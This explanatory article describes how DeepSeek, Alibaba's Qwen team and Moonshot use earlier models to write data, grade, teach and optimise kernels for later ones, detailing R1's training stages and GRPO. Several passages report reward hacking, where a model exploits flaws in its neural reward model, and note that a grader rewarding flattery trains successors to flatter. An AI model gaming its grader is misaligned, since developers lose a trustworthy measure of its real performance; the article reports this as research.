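# How DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot use their own models to train the next ones

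## What does it mean for a model to help train its successor?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that a developer adjusts step by step as the program processes training material. People wrote most of the material used to train the first generations of these models. Developers now give part of the work to their existing models, which may write training examples for a later model, mark its answers, or supply its practice exercises.

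Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI, have publicly described parts of this practice. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters (or "weights"). A successor is a later model from the same developer, trained partly with the help of an earlier one. The earlier model can be a released product or an unreleased version from a few weeks before.

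### The three developers

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded, and took its first outside money only in 2026. According to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026), Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in that round, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. A second, larger round followed in the autumn, and Liang still owns about 67 per cent of the company after that, according to an estimate in ITHome's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026).

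DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, the reasoning model that made the company widely known, in January 2025. V3.1 and V3.2 followed later that year, and a preview of V4 came out in April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). V4 came in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. In September, DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, and announced that it would phase out the much larger V4-Pro because the new model did better on performance, cost and speed. It updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October.

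Qwen belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group. The line began with a chatbot in April 2023 and reached Qwen3 in April 2025 (VentureBeat, 2025). Qwen3.5 came next, and its first open-weight model had 397 billion parameters, according to Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities*. The first open-weight Qwen3.6 model, a small one with 35 billion parameters, appeared in April 2026 (CnTechPost, *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to rival larger AI models in coding*, 2026). On 3 August Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and which the company describes as built on Qwen3.5. Alibaba put the weights online within a week, a first for the Max tier. Later models may not be as open. Alibaba sells the Qwen4-Max Preview of November 2026 only by subscription, and it has disclosed neither the model's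 size nor any plan to release its weights, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

Moonshot AI is based in Beijing. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, founded it in early 2023. *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, puts its valuation at about US$50 billion. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters, in July 2025, followed by K2.5 and K2.6. In July 2026 it launched K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents as the first open model of that size. The three developers compete but have financial ties. Alibaba and Tencent both hold stakes in Moonshot, and Tencent is also an investor in DeepSeek.

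### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. The first is pre-training, in which the model processes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The text needs no labels, which *Large Language Models Post-training*, a survey by Tie and colleagues (2025), names as a main advantage of the method. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The result of pre-training is a base model, which can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

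Post-training teaches the model those habits. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The computation is much the same as in pre-training, but the data consists of good answers that a person or a model has to produce.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without giving it finished answers to copy. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure marks them, and the parameters shift so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries an equation eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences by the spread of the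 scores, then updates the model to make the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. An answer key can score an equation and a set of tests can score a program, but an essay has neither, so the developer needs a judge to score it.

V4 went through these stages in order, and then through distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of others. From the pre-trained base model, DeepSeek's researchers made separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and put each through SFT and then GRPO. They then distilled the specialists into one model.

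Model-written material can enter at any of these stages, but developers don't always want it. The V4 team filtered mass-produced automatic text out of the web pages it assembled for pre-training. This was to reduce the risk of model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models learn from the unselected output of other models. The same team used models heavily in post-training. These choices are consistent because text that a developer commissions and checks is different from text that has accumulated on the web. Much of what follows depends on how good the checking is.

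### What open weights reveal

An outsider who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, count its parameters, study its architecture, test its behaviour and train it further. Each weight is the sum of a very long series of small adjustments, and the weights contain no record of those adjustments. Researchers can sometimes extract passages that a model has memorised, but nobody can recover the list of training documents from the weights, or find out which examples a person wrote and which came from a model.

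For that, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to write down. The V4 model card, a short factual sheet from DeepSeek (2026), puts the weights and code under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. It describes the pre-training data only as public information from the internet plus licensed datasets. For the later phase, it mentions question-and-answer pairs that the company constructs "manually or automatically", and "automatically" is the card's only hint that a model was involved. The entry for "model dependencies" is "N/A". That field probably concerns building on another released model, so the entry is not false, but the card doesn't mention that more than ten teacher models helped train V4, which the technical report does disclose.

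Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report or model card, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists its training data and methods as undisclosed. A companion article, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, lists the same for K3 at its launch, when Moonshot was promising a technical report. People can therefore download a model without knowing which earlier models helped train it.

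### Six jobs for an existing model

The published accounts, taken together, show existing models doing six kinds of work for later ones.

1. Writing text. The Qwen team reports in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that it used several Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbook passages, questions with answers, and code for Qwen3's pre-training.
2. Writing reasoning. Many models now produce a chain of thought, the working that comes before a final answer, and a later model can learn from that working. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the reasoning of R1, a case that Tie and colleagues single out in their history.
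3. Grading. For tasks without an answer key, the V4 team had the model in training write assessments of attempts against a rubric, and turned those assessments into scores.
4. Building tasks and environments. A model that is to act as an agent, using software over many steps, needs somewhere to practise. For Kimi K2, Moonshot's researchers used language models to invent more than 20,000 software tools, along with tasks that call for them and simulated users (*Kimi K2*, 2025).
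5. Teaching. In V4's final merging stage, the student model wrote the text and the specialists supplied target probabilities for each token of it.
6. Doing the research. Moonshot reports that in the late stages of K3's development an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips.

In the first five jobs, the existing model shapes the text, scores, exercises and targets that its successor learns from, so its errors can pass into the successor's behaviour. For example, a grader that rewards flattery trains the successor to flatter graders. Kernel work is different because a faster kernel that computes the same result has little effect on the successor's behaviour, but lets the developer train it sooner or more cheaply. Kernel work is also the job most like what a human AI researcher does, so it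 tends to attract the most attention.

There is little evidence for this claim. Moonshot AI makes it in a single sentence, without saying how much time the work saved or how much people specified or corrected. In Moonshot's own test, several models each worked alone in identical sandboxes for up to 24 hours on four kernel tasks. K3 came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and well ahead of three other American models. This makes it believable that K3 could do such work, but it does not show how much the work contributed to K3.

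These jobs are also not always distinct. In V4, the model being trained is also the grader, and the researchers trained it at both tasks together. The teachers started from the same base as the final model, rather than being its predecessors. According to DeepSeek, as reported in Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, the October update to V4.1-Flash improved the model through reinforcement learning "based on self-feedback". That phrase could mean that the model grades its own answers, runs its own tests, or does something else.

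### Self-training before 2025

The idea is older than any of these companies. In 1995 David Yarowsky published a method for teaching a program to tell apart the senses of a word like "plant". He began with a few labelled examples, let the program label the rest, kept the labels with the highest confidence, and trained it again on the enlarged set. Researchers were calling this kind of procedure self-training before today's language models existed.

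Three papers from 2022, each mainly by researchers in the United States, applied it to large language models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had it write out reasoning for questions with known answers, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Where the model failed, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that would lead there. Then they repeated the cycle. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting model scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the same model trained to answer directly, and roughly matched a model thirty times its size.

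A model can learn from its own output if it trains only on its successful attempts. If it solves a certain kind of problem one time in four, sixteen attempts will include at least one success about 99 per cent of the time. The successes are better than the model's ordinary work, so a model that learns to imitate them will succeed more often. The new information comes from the answer key used to select them. But because selection depends only on the final answer, the training set can also include attempts that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

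In *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on its own output without an answer key. Starting from 175 tasks written by people, GPT-3 generated about 52,000 new instructions with worked examples, and an automatic filter removed near-duplicates before training. The trained model followed instructions far better than the original and nearly as well as a version OpenAI had trained with human-written data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a short list of written principles. They then had a model choose the less harmful of two answers and trained on its choices instead of human judgements of harm, though people still judged helpfulness.

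Together, these papers, published two years or more before R1, cover the second and third jobs on the list, writing reasoning and writing tasks, and part of the fourth, grading. The survey by Tie and colleagues, last updated in March 2025, has a section each on learning from AI feedback and synthetic datasets. As far as their reports show, the Chinese developers' contribution has been to work at larger scale, combine several jobs in one pipeline, and describe some of it while also giving away the weights.

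### Two questions

It is unclear whether any of this amounts to AI improving AI. In recursive self-improvement, the strong form of that idea, an AI system improves its successors and each successor is better at making the next improvement. A model that drafts exercises for the next model may fit that description, or it may be doing a contractor's work, at lower cost and around the clock, under the direction of the same engineers. A better successor doesn't show which is true, because much else changes between releases. DeepSeek credits V4.1-Flash's results to new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning. Moonshot attributes K3's roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2 to changes in architecture and refined training and data recipes. Neither company has published a figure for how much its own models contributed.

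It is also unclear whether any Western regulator can reach these pipelines, because the companies are Chinese and the training is over before a model is released. Under an MIT licence, anyone who has downloaded the weights can also pass them on. A European or American authority that wanted to know who wrote the training data, or what did the grading, would have to get the answer from a firm in Hangzhou or Beijing. Chinese regulators are better placed, and have opened a data-security probe into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to a report in The Information cited by The Straits Times.

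## How did DeepSeek get from R1-Zero to R1?

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, the pre-trained model underneath its V3 chatbot, without first training it on examples of worked reasoning. To make R1, it started again from V3-Base, so none of R1-Zero's parameters went into R1. It trained R1 on text from R1-Zero and other DeepSeek models and on the work of human annotators, with two rounds of reinforcement learning along the way.

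DeepSeek released its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with the models in January 2025. Nature published a peer-reviewed account with a long supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that September, and DeepSeek revised its original report in January 2026. The later versions matter more here because the first was vague about who wrote the training examples.

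### Training without examples

V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A base model only continues text, so the researchers put each question in a short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks about the problem and then answers, with separate markers around each part. It gives no advice on how to reason, such as an instruction to check the working, because the researchers wanted to see what the model would do without it.

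The Nature supplement describes between 80,000 and 90,000 reasoning problems. About 26,000 are maths questions from exams and competitions, and 17,000 come from programming contests. Another 8,000 are real bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rest are 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Outsiders initially knew less about the training data, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025), an independent study of the model, could only attribute to "unknown sources".

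Software can check the answers to all of these problems. For a maths question, it compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against hidden tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct. Another rule rewards the model for putting its thinking between the right markers.

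According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, developers had commonly given a model both the correct answer and the steps to reach it, so somebody had to write the steps. R1-Zero's training needed only the answers.

### How GRPO uses the scores

GRPO, as described earlier, scores the model's attempts at a question against one another. In a group of G attempts, attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets an "advantage":

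Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at an equation are right, so the mean reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the mean, and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

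Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If one attempt in sixteen is right, it gets +3.87, but if fifteen are right, each of those gets only +0.26. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, they don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

The parameters then move in whatever direction increases this quantity, averaged over the questions:

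(1/G) × Σ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − βD ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model assigns to attempt i, divided by the probability that the model assigned to it when writing it. At the start of an update ρᵢ is 1. The total rises when a right attempt becomes more probable or a wrong one becomes less probable, and the "clip" limits how much a single update can raise it this way. If ε is 0.2, a right attempt from the example contributes 1.1 × 1.73 = 1.91 once it has become 10 per cent more probable. At 20 per cent it contributes 2.08, and beyond that the contribution stops growing, so a single batch of attempts gives no incentive to raise the probability further.

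D is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Let s be the probability of the attempt under the reference copy divided by its probability under the updated model. Then D = s − ln s − 1, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. β sets how much the penalty counts. In a smaller experiment on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek set β to 0.001. Each step used 32 questions with sixteen attempts at each, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest model. This let the model move far from its starting point, but only gradually.

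The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another network, about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. This takes a lot of memory and computing time, and the prediction is hard to make when a long answer may reverse its earlier steps. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on its default setting and nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage seems to be that it needs less memory, computing time and tuning.

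### What R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high-school students. V3-Base started at 15.6 per cent. The January 2025 report gives R1-Zero's final score as 71.0 per cent, but later versions and Nature Asia's press release give 77.9. The later figure is better to use because it comes from the peer-reviewed account. Both final scores are averages over many attempts at each question. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the January figure to 86.7.

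Most of R1-Zero's improvement came on difficult problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems that people have graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, it quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent on levels 1 to 3 and stayed there, while its score on level 5 rose from about 55 to 90 per cent during training.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to go back over its own reasoning. DeepSeek had three experts choose words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that R1-Zero used them five to seven times as often by the end of training. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, phrases like "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where the model reconsiders what it has written. In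 one example, an intermediate version stops partway through an equation, notes an "aha moment" and starts again.

These observations show that training made such words more common, but not how much of the higher score comes from reconsidering, because answers also got longer, algebra improved and self-correction increased during the same run.

To keep test questions out of the training data, DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with an evaluation question. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the method misses paraphrases. A competition held after training is a fairer test. On the 2025 AIME, R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and OpenAI's o1 solved 80 per cent. This suggests that memorised questions account for little of R1's score, though DeepSeek does not report a 2025 AIME result for R1-Zero.

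### What R1-Zero lacked

R1-Zero was good at getting answers but presented them poorly. It mixed languages within a single chain of thought, probably because V3-Base's training text was mostly Chinese and English and the reward didn't favour using only one. Its reasoning was hard to read, and its closing summary gave only the final answer. These problems were predictable because the reward depended only on the answer and the markers.

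The scores that DeepSeek published for V3, R1-Zero and R1 show the difference this made:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, school maths competition (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese school maths competition (%) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
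| IF-Eval, following explicit instructions (%) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests (win rate, %) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

With the January AIME figure, the extra stages that produced R1 seemed to add almost nine points in mathematics. With the later figure, they add about two, and R1-Zero scores higher than R1 on the Chinese competition and the science questions. Most of the improvement in mathematics had therefore already happened in R1-Zero. The extra stages made R1 much better at programming and usable as an assistant.

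### Stage one of R1: the cold start

DeepSeek calls the first stage of R1's training the cold start. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a small set of good, readable reasoning examples so that the next round of reinforcement learning would begin from a model that already wrote in the right form.

The January 2025 report lists several ways of collecting such examples that the team had "explored", without saying which it relied on. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, an early commentary, took them to be synthetic data from R1-Zero. That was right about the raw material but leaves out a good deal. According to the Nature supplement, the process went roughly like this:

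1. Researchers gathered thousands of reasoning questions, and R1-Zero wrote several attempts at each.
2. Software discarded attempts with wrong final answers, using an algebra program to compare mathematical expressions. It also discarded attempts that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
4. Researchers used those rewritten examples in a prompt, and a language model rewrote more of the data in the same style. DeepSeek-V3 polished the reasoning, translated it into the language of the question where necessary, and wrote a clear solution from it. Its instructions were to add no new reasoning and not to try solving the problem itself.
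5. Annotators checked all of the model-written text.

The supplement describes the human and automated work in separate passages, so the order of the middle steps is the most likely reading but isn't certain. It gives the number of examples only as "thousands" and doesn't include the number of annotators or the share of examples they rewrote by hand.

R1-Zero produced the solutions, people set the style, V3 rewrote most of the solutions in that style, and people reviewed the result. V3 also wrote short answers to trivial sums such as 1 + 1, following examples in its prompt, so that the new model wouldn't write pages of reasoning about them.

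The programming examples first needed test cases. DeepSeek collected problems from two contest sites, 5,151 from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but neither site publishes its test cases. So DeepSeek had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write small programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones meant to make slow solutions run out of time. The researchers ran known correct submissions on these tests and threw out any test that a correct program appeared to fail. From the rest, they kept the tests that caught mistakes in known incorrect submissions.

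DeepSeek said its motive for this work was "primarily product-driven". Users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person thinking, so the annotated examples use the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 often writes "I". The researchers acknowledge that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The cold start seems to have improved R1's programming as well as its style. DeepSeek tested three intermediate versions of R1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Judging by their order, these should correspond to the ends of the first three stages. The earliest solved 73 per cent of the medium problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while R1-Zero, after far more computation, solved 59 and 17 per cent. So V3-Base apparently overtook R1-Zero at programming after imitating a few thousand examples, many of which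 R1-Zero had written. One likely reason is that the examples contained only R1-Zero's successes, which V3 had cleaned up. The specially built programming data may also have helped, and DeepSeek doesn't separate the two effects.

### Stage two: reasoning again, in one language

DeepSeek then trained the fine-tuned model with the same kind of reinforcement learning it had used for R1-Zero, but added a language-consistency reward directly to the reward for a correct answer. The new reward measures the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language.

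If a correct answer earns 1 point and language consistency adds between 0 and 1, a correct answer with 80 per cent of its words in the intended language scores 1.8, while a wrong answer entirely in that language scores 1. A correct answer therefore never scores below a wrong one, however much it mixes languages, and the more consistent of two correct answers scores higher.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a small model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores dropped slightly. DeepSeek accepted that loss for readability, overruling what the correctness reward alone would have produced.

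In this stage, the model in training generated the text, and rules determined the scores. On LiveCodeBench, the share of medium problems solved rose from 73 to 82 per cent, and the share of hard problems from 23 to 30 per cent.

### Stage three: 800,000 examples

When the reasoning scores stopped improving, DeepSeek used the resulting RL checkpoint to generate training data. The model wrote several answers to each of a large set of questions, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. This method, called rejection sampling, applies the same principle as the 2022 papers on self-training at a much larger scale. It yielded about 600,000 examples.

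Fixed rules could check many of these answers. For others, the team gave V3 the question, a reference answer and the checkpoint's answer, and had it judge whether the checkpoint's answer was correct. This let them use more kinds of questions, because V3 can recognise a right answer worded differently from the reference, which a simple comparison would miss. The team also filtered out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

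Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and the model's knowledge of itself rather than hard reasoning. DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data, and for some tasks had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer. It told the model to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and to begin by working out what the user really needs. Annotators then checked the results for accuracy.

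The published table lists 804,745 examples. Of these, 395,285 are mathematics and 211,129 are code, with smaller numbers for science and logic. The other 177,812 are general requests. The reasoning examples are much longer, at around 6,000 to 7,000 tokens each in mathematics and code compared with 1,400 for general requests, so the four reasoning categories make up about 94 per cent of the text. The whole set is about 4.3 billion tokens, or one for every 3,400 that V3-Base processed in pre-training.

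DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on this set. Some secondary accounts get this step wrong. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), for example, describes the fine-tuning as a continuation of the RL checkpoint, but DeepSeek's main text and list of settings both name V3-Base. On DeepSeek's account, then, everything the checkpoint gained from reinforcement learning had to reach the next model through the checkpoint's written answers, and evidently most of it did. The version of R1 after this stage solved 81 per cent of LiveCodeBench's medium problems and 33 per cent of its hard ones, compared with 82 and 30 per cent for the version before it.

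DeepSeek estimates that producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000 H800 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for training R1. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000. Many headlines repeated that figure, which excludes the cost of pre-training V3-Base.

### Stage four: why the reward models came last

Until the final round of reinforcement learning, nearly all the scores came from rules or from V3 comparing an answer with a reference. The final round added about 66,000 questions about general helpfulness and 12,000 about harmlessness, which have no reference answers. To score these, DeepSeek trained two neural reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on ranked sets of model-written answers. These networks predict which of several answers people would prefer. Mathematics, code and logic questions kept their rule-based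 rewards.

DeepSeek had kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training because of reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit flaws in its grader instead of doing the task better. A fixed comparison with an answer key leaves little to exploit. A neural reward model has biases, and the model being trained has thousands of steps in a long run to find them. Retraining the reward model repeatedly would add cost and complicate the pipeline.

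The Nature supplement gives direct evidence of the problem. When DeepSeek trained a model against the helpfulness reward model, its reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. It's hard to define a single step and harder to check automatically whether it is correct, and in DeepSeek's experience such models "inevitably" lead to reward hacking.

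*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains the order of the stages by arguing that preference rewards are only feasible once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. That fits the evidence, although DeepSeek did not publish a version with the order reversed. To reduce interference with the reasoning, DeepSeek had the helpfulness model judge only the final summary, while the harmlessness model judged the whole response.

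After this stage, R1 scored 63.7 per cent on a test of factual questions in Chinese, below V3's 68.0. DeepSeek says this was because safety training made R1 refuse some of the questions, and that R1 would have scored above 70 per cent without that training.

### Smaller models trained on R1's examples

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, so DeepSeek was using its own model's output to train models made by other companies. It used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

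The results were strong for models of this size. The smallest scored 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 per cent, not far below R1.

To test whether the small models needed a teacher, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench against 57.2 for the distilled version. The gap was smaller on PhD-level science (55.0 against 62.1) and on MATH (91.6 against 94.3). The distilled model scored higher on every test that DeepSeek reported and took much less computation to train.

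This is good evidence for using a strong model to train smaller ones, but weaker evidence about how to build a stronger one. The Qwen model was imitating reasoning that a much larger network had learned in an expensive run, and nothing in the comparison shows distillation producing a student better than its teacher. DeepSeek's researchers agree that progress at the frontier may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning. They also report that reinforcement learning after distillation brought significant further gains, but they left those results out of the paper.

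### How much of this was "self-evolution"?

DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's training as "self-evolution" and says the model's thinking time grew through intrinsic development, not external adjustments. The term is partly justified, because nobody wrote the reasoning that R1-Zero learned from or told it to reconsider its steps or write longer answers. Those habits spread because answers that contained them were more often right.

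But people had made the choices that directed the process. They picked the problems, supplied or collected the answer keys, and excluded questions they couldn't score, such as proofs. They wrote the reward rules and a template that told the model to think before answering. They also chose the size of the starting model. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the longer those models wrote, the more they repeated themselves. Pure reinforcement learning worked only when the team moved to models of 32 billion parameters and above.

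The starting model, V3-Base, had also been pre-trained on text that included large amounts of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that some of the web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but it denies that R1's success depended on training on its rivals' output, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

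To test whether borrowed reasoning explained the results, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the standard version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. This supports the view that the method works without examples from a reasoning model. It also seems to conflict with the claim that 7-billion-parameter models failed to improve, unless a specialised maths model is a better starting point than a general one of the same size.

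Humans contributed even more to R1. According to the supplement, the lively reasoning style that impressed users "primarily" reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and does not indicate autonomous problem-solving ability. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how researchers arrive at ideas, reconstructs R1 as a series of decisions by the team. Earlier work had depended on costly supervised data, so the team tried doing without it. The team then found R1-Zero's output hard to read, so it added back a small amount of human-designed data.

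DeepSeek also tried a method closer to self-evolution in the strict sense. Inspired by the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the team built a loop in which a value model guided a search for answers. Those answers then trained both the main model and the value model, with the aim of improving both each round. The method didn't scale, because a text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and the value model was too hard to train well. The researchers say their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work, but for R1 they succeeded by checking answers against an answer key instead.

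## How does one model's output become the next model's training data?

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 4.3 billion tokens of examples, most of them written by models. The Qwen team and Moonshot have also used existing models to write text for pre-training, which uses trillions of tokens. Most of that text has no answer key to check it against. All three developers also use models as teachers that supply probabilities for text the student model writes.

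### Code from an older model

*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case. Qwen2.5-Coder is a family of six programming models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. To make training data for it, the Qwen team had its predecessor, CodeQwen1.5, write large amounts of code, then ran the code and kept only what executed.

This check catches many invented details, because a program that calls a nonexistent function will usually crash. It is weaker than the hidden tests DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, because a sorting program that returns its list unsorted would still run and pass the check.

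The team trained the models on 5.2 trillion tokens in the main stage, of which 70 per cent was code, 20 per cent general text and 10 per cent mathematics, and then on about 300 billion tokens of long code. The code in the main stage included synthetic code, public code from GitHub and web pages that mix code with explanation, but Hui and colleagues give no figure for the synthetic share.

Models also helped select human-written text. The team filtered the web pages in four rounds with small classifiers, and each round improved a 1.5-billion-parameter test model. Its average score on two basic programming tests rose from 41.6 to 46.8 per cent. Larger classifiers brought no significant benefit, perhaps because the surface features that small ones use are enough for this job.

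To make fine-tuning data, the team gave a language model snippets of human code, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and the model wrote an instruction that might have led to each one. A code model then wrote a new answer to each instruction. Another model scored each pair on a weighted checklist that included correctness, difficulty, clarity and whether a beginner could learn from the example, so that the team could discard weak pairs. Software also checked the code for syntax errors and ran it against automatically generated tests when the problem was self-contained.

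For programming languages with few examples, the team set up several model instances, each specialising in one language. The instances discussed possible exercises with one another and kept a record of what they had already produced to avoid repeating it.

### Trillions of tokens for Qwen3

Qwen3's pre-training set has 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5's, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways older models enlarged it.

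The first was transcription. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images as well as text, to read the text in a large collection of PDF-like documents. Qwen2.5 then cleaned up the transcribed text. This produced "trillions" of tokens.

The second was writing new text. Qwen2.5 and two specialised versions, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, generated the trillions of tokens of textbook passages, questions and code mentioned earlier, covering dozens of subjects.

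In transcription, the models can only damage content that people supplied, for instance by misreading a formula or replacing an unusual word with a more likely one. In composition, the content comes from whatever the older models had learned, so if Qwen2.5 writes a wrong explanation of entropy, there is no original page to compare it with.

The team gives no exact quantities. If "trillions" means at least two trillion for each method, and all of that text went into the final set, then models transcribed or wrote at least four trillion of the 36 trillion tokens, or one in nine. The real share could be much higher. The share was also higher later in training. After a general stage of more than 30 trillion tokens, the team trained the models on about five trillion higher-quality tokens, with a larger proportion of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text.

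To choose what went into the mixture, the team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for qualities such as educational value, subject and safety, and tested different mixtures on small models. These labels may have filtered out some bad synthetic text. The team doesn't describe any check specifically for the composed text, such as the requirement that CodeQwen1.5's programs run.

The Qwen team does not separate the effect of the synthetic text from that of other changes, so how much the synthetic text helped is hard to tell. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 65.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.1 for the Qwen2.5 base model of the same size. It also matched or beat a Qwen2.5 model more than twice its size on most tests. But Qwen3 was trained on twice as much text, in about four times as many languages, and had some changes to its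 architecture.

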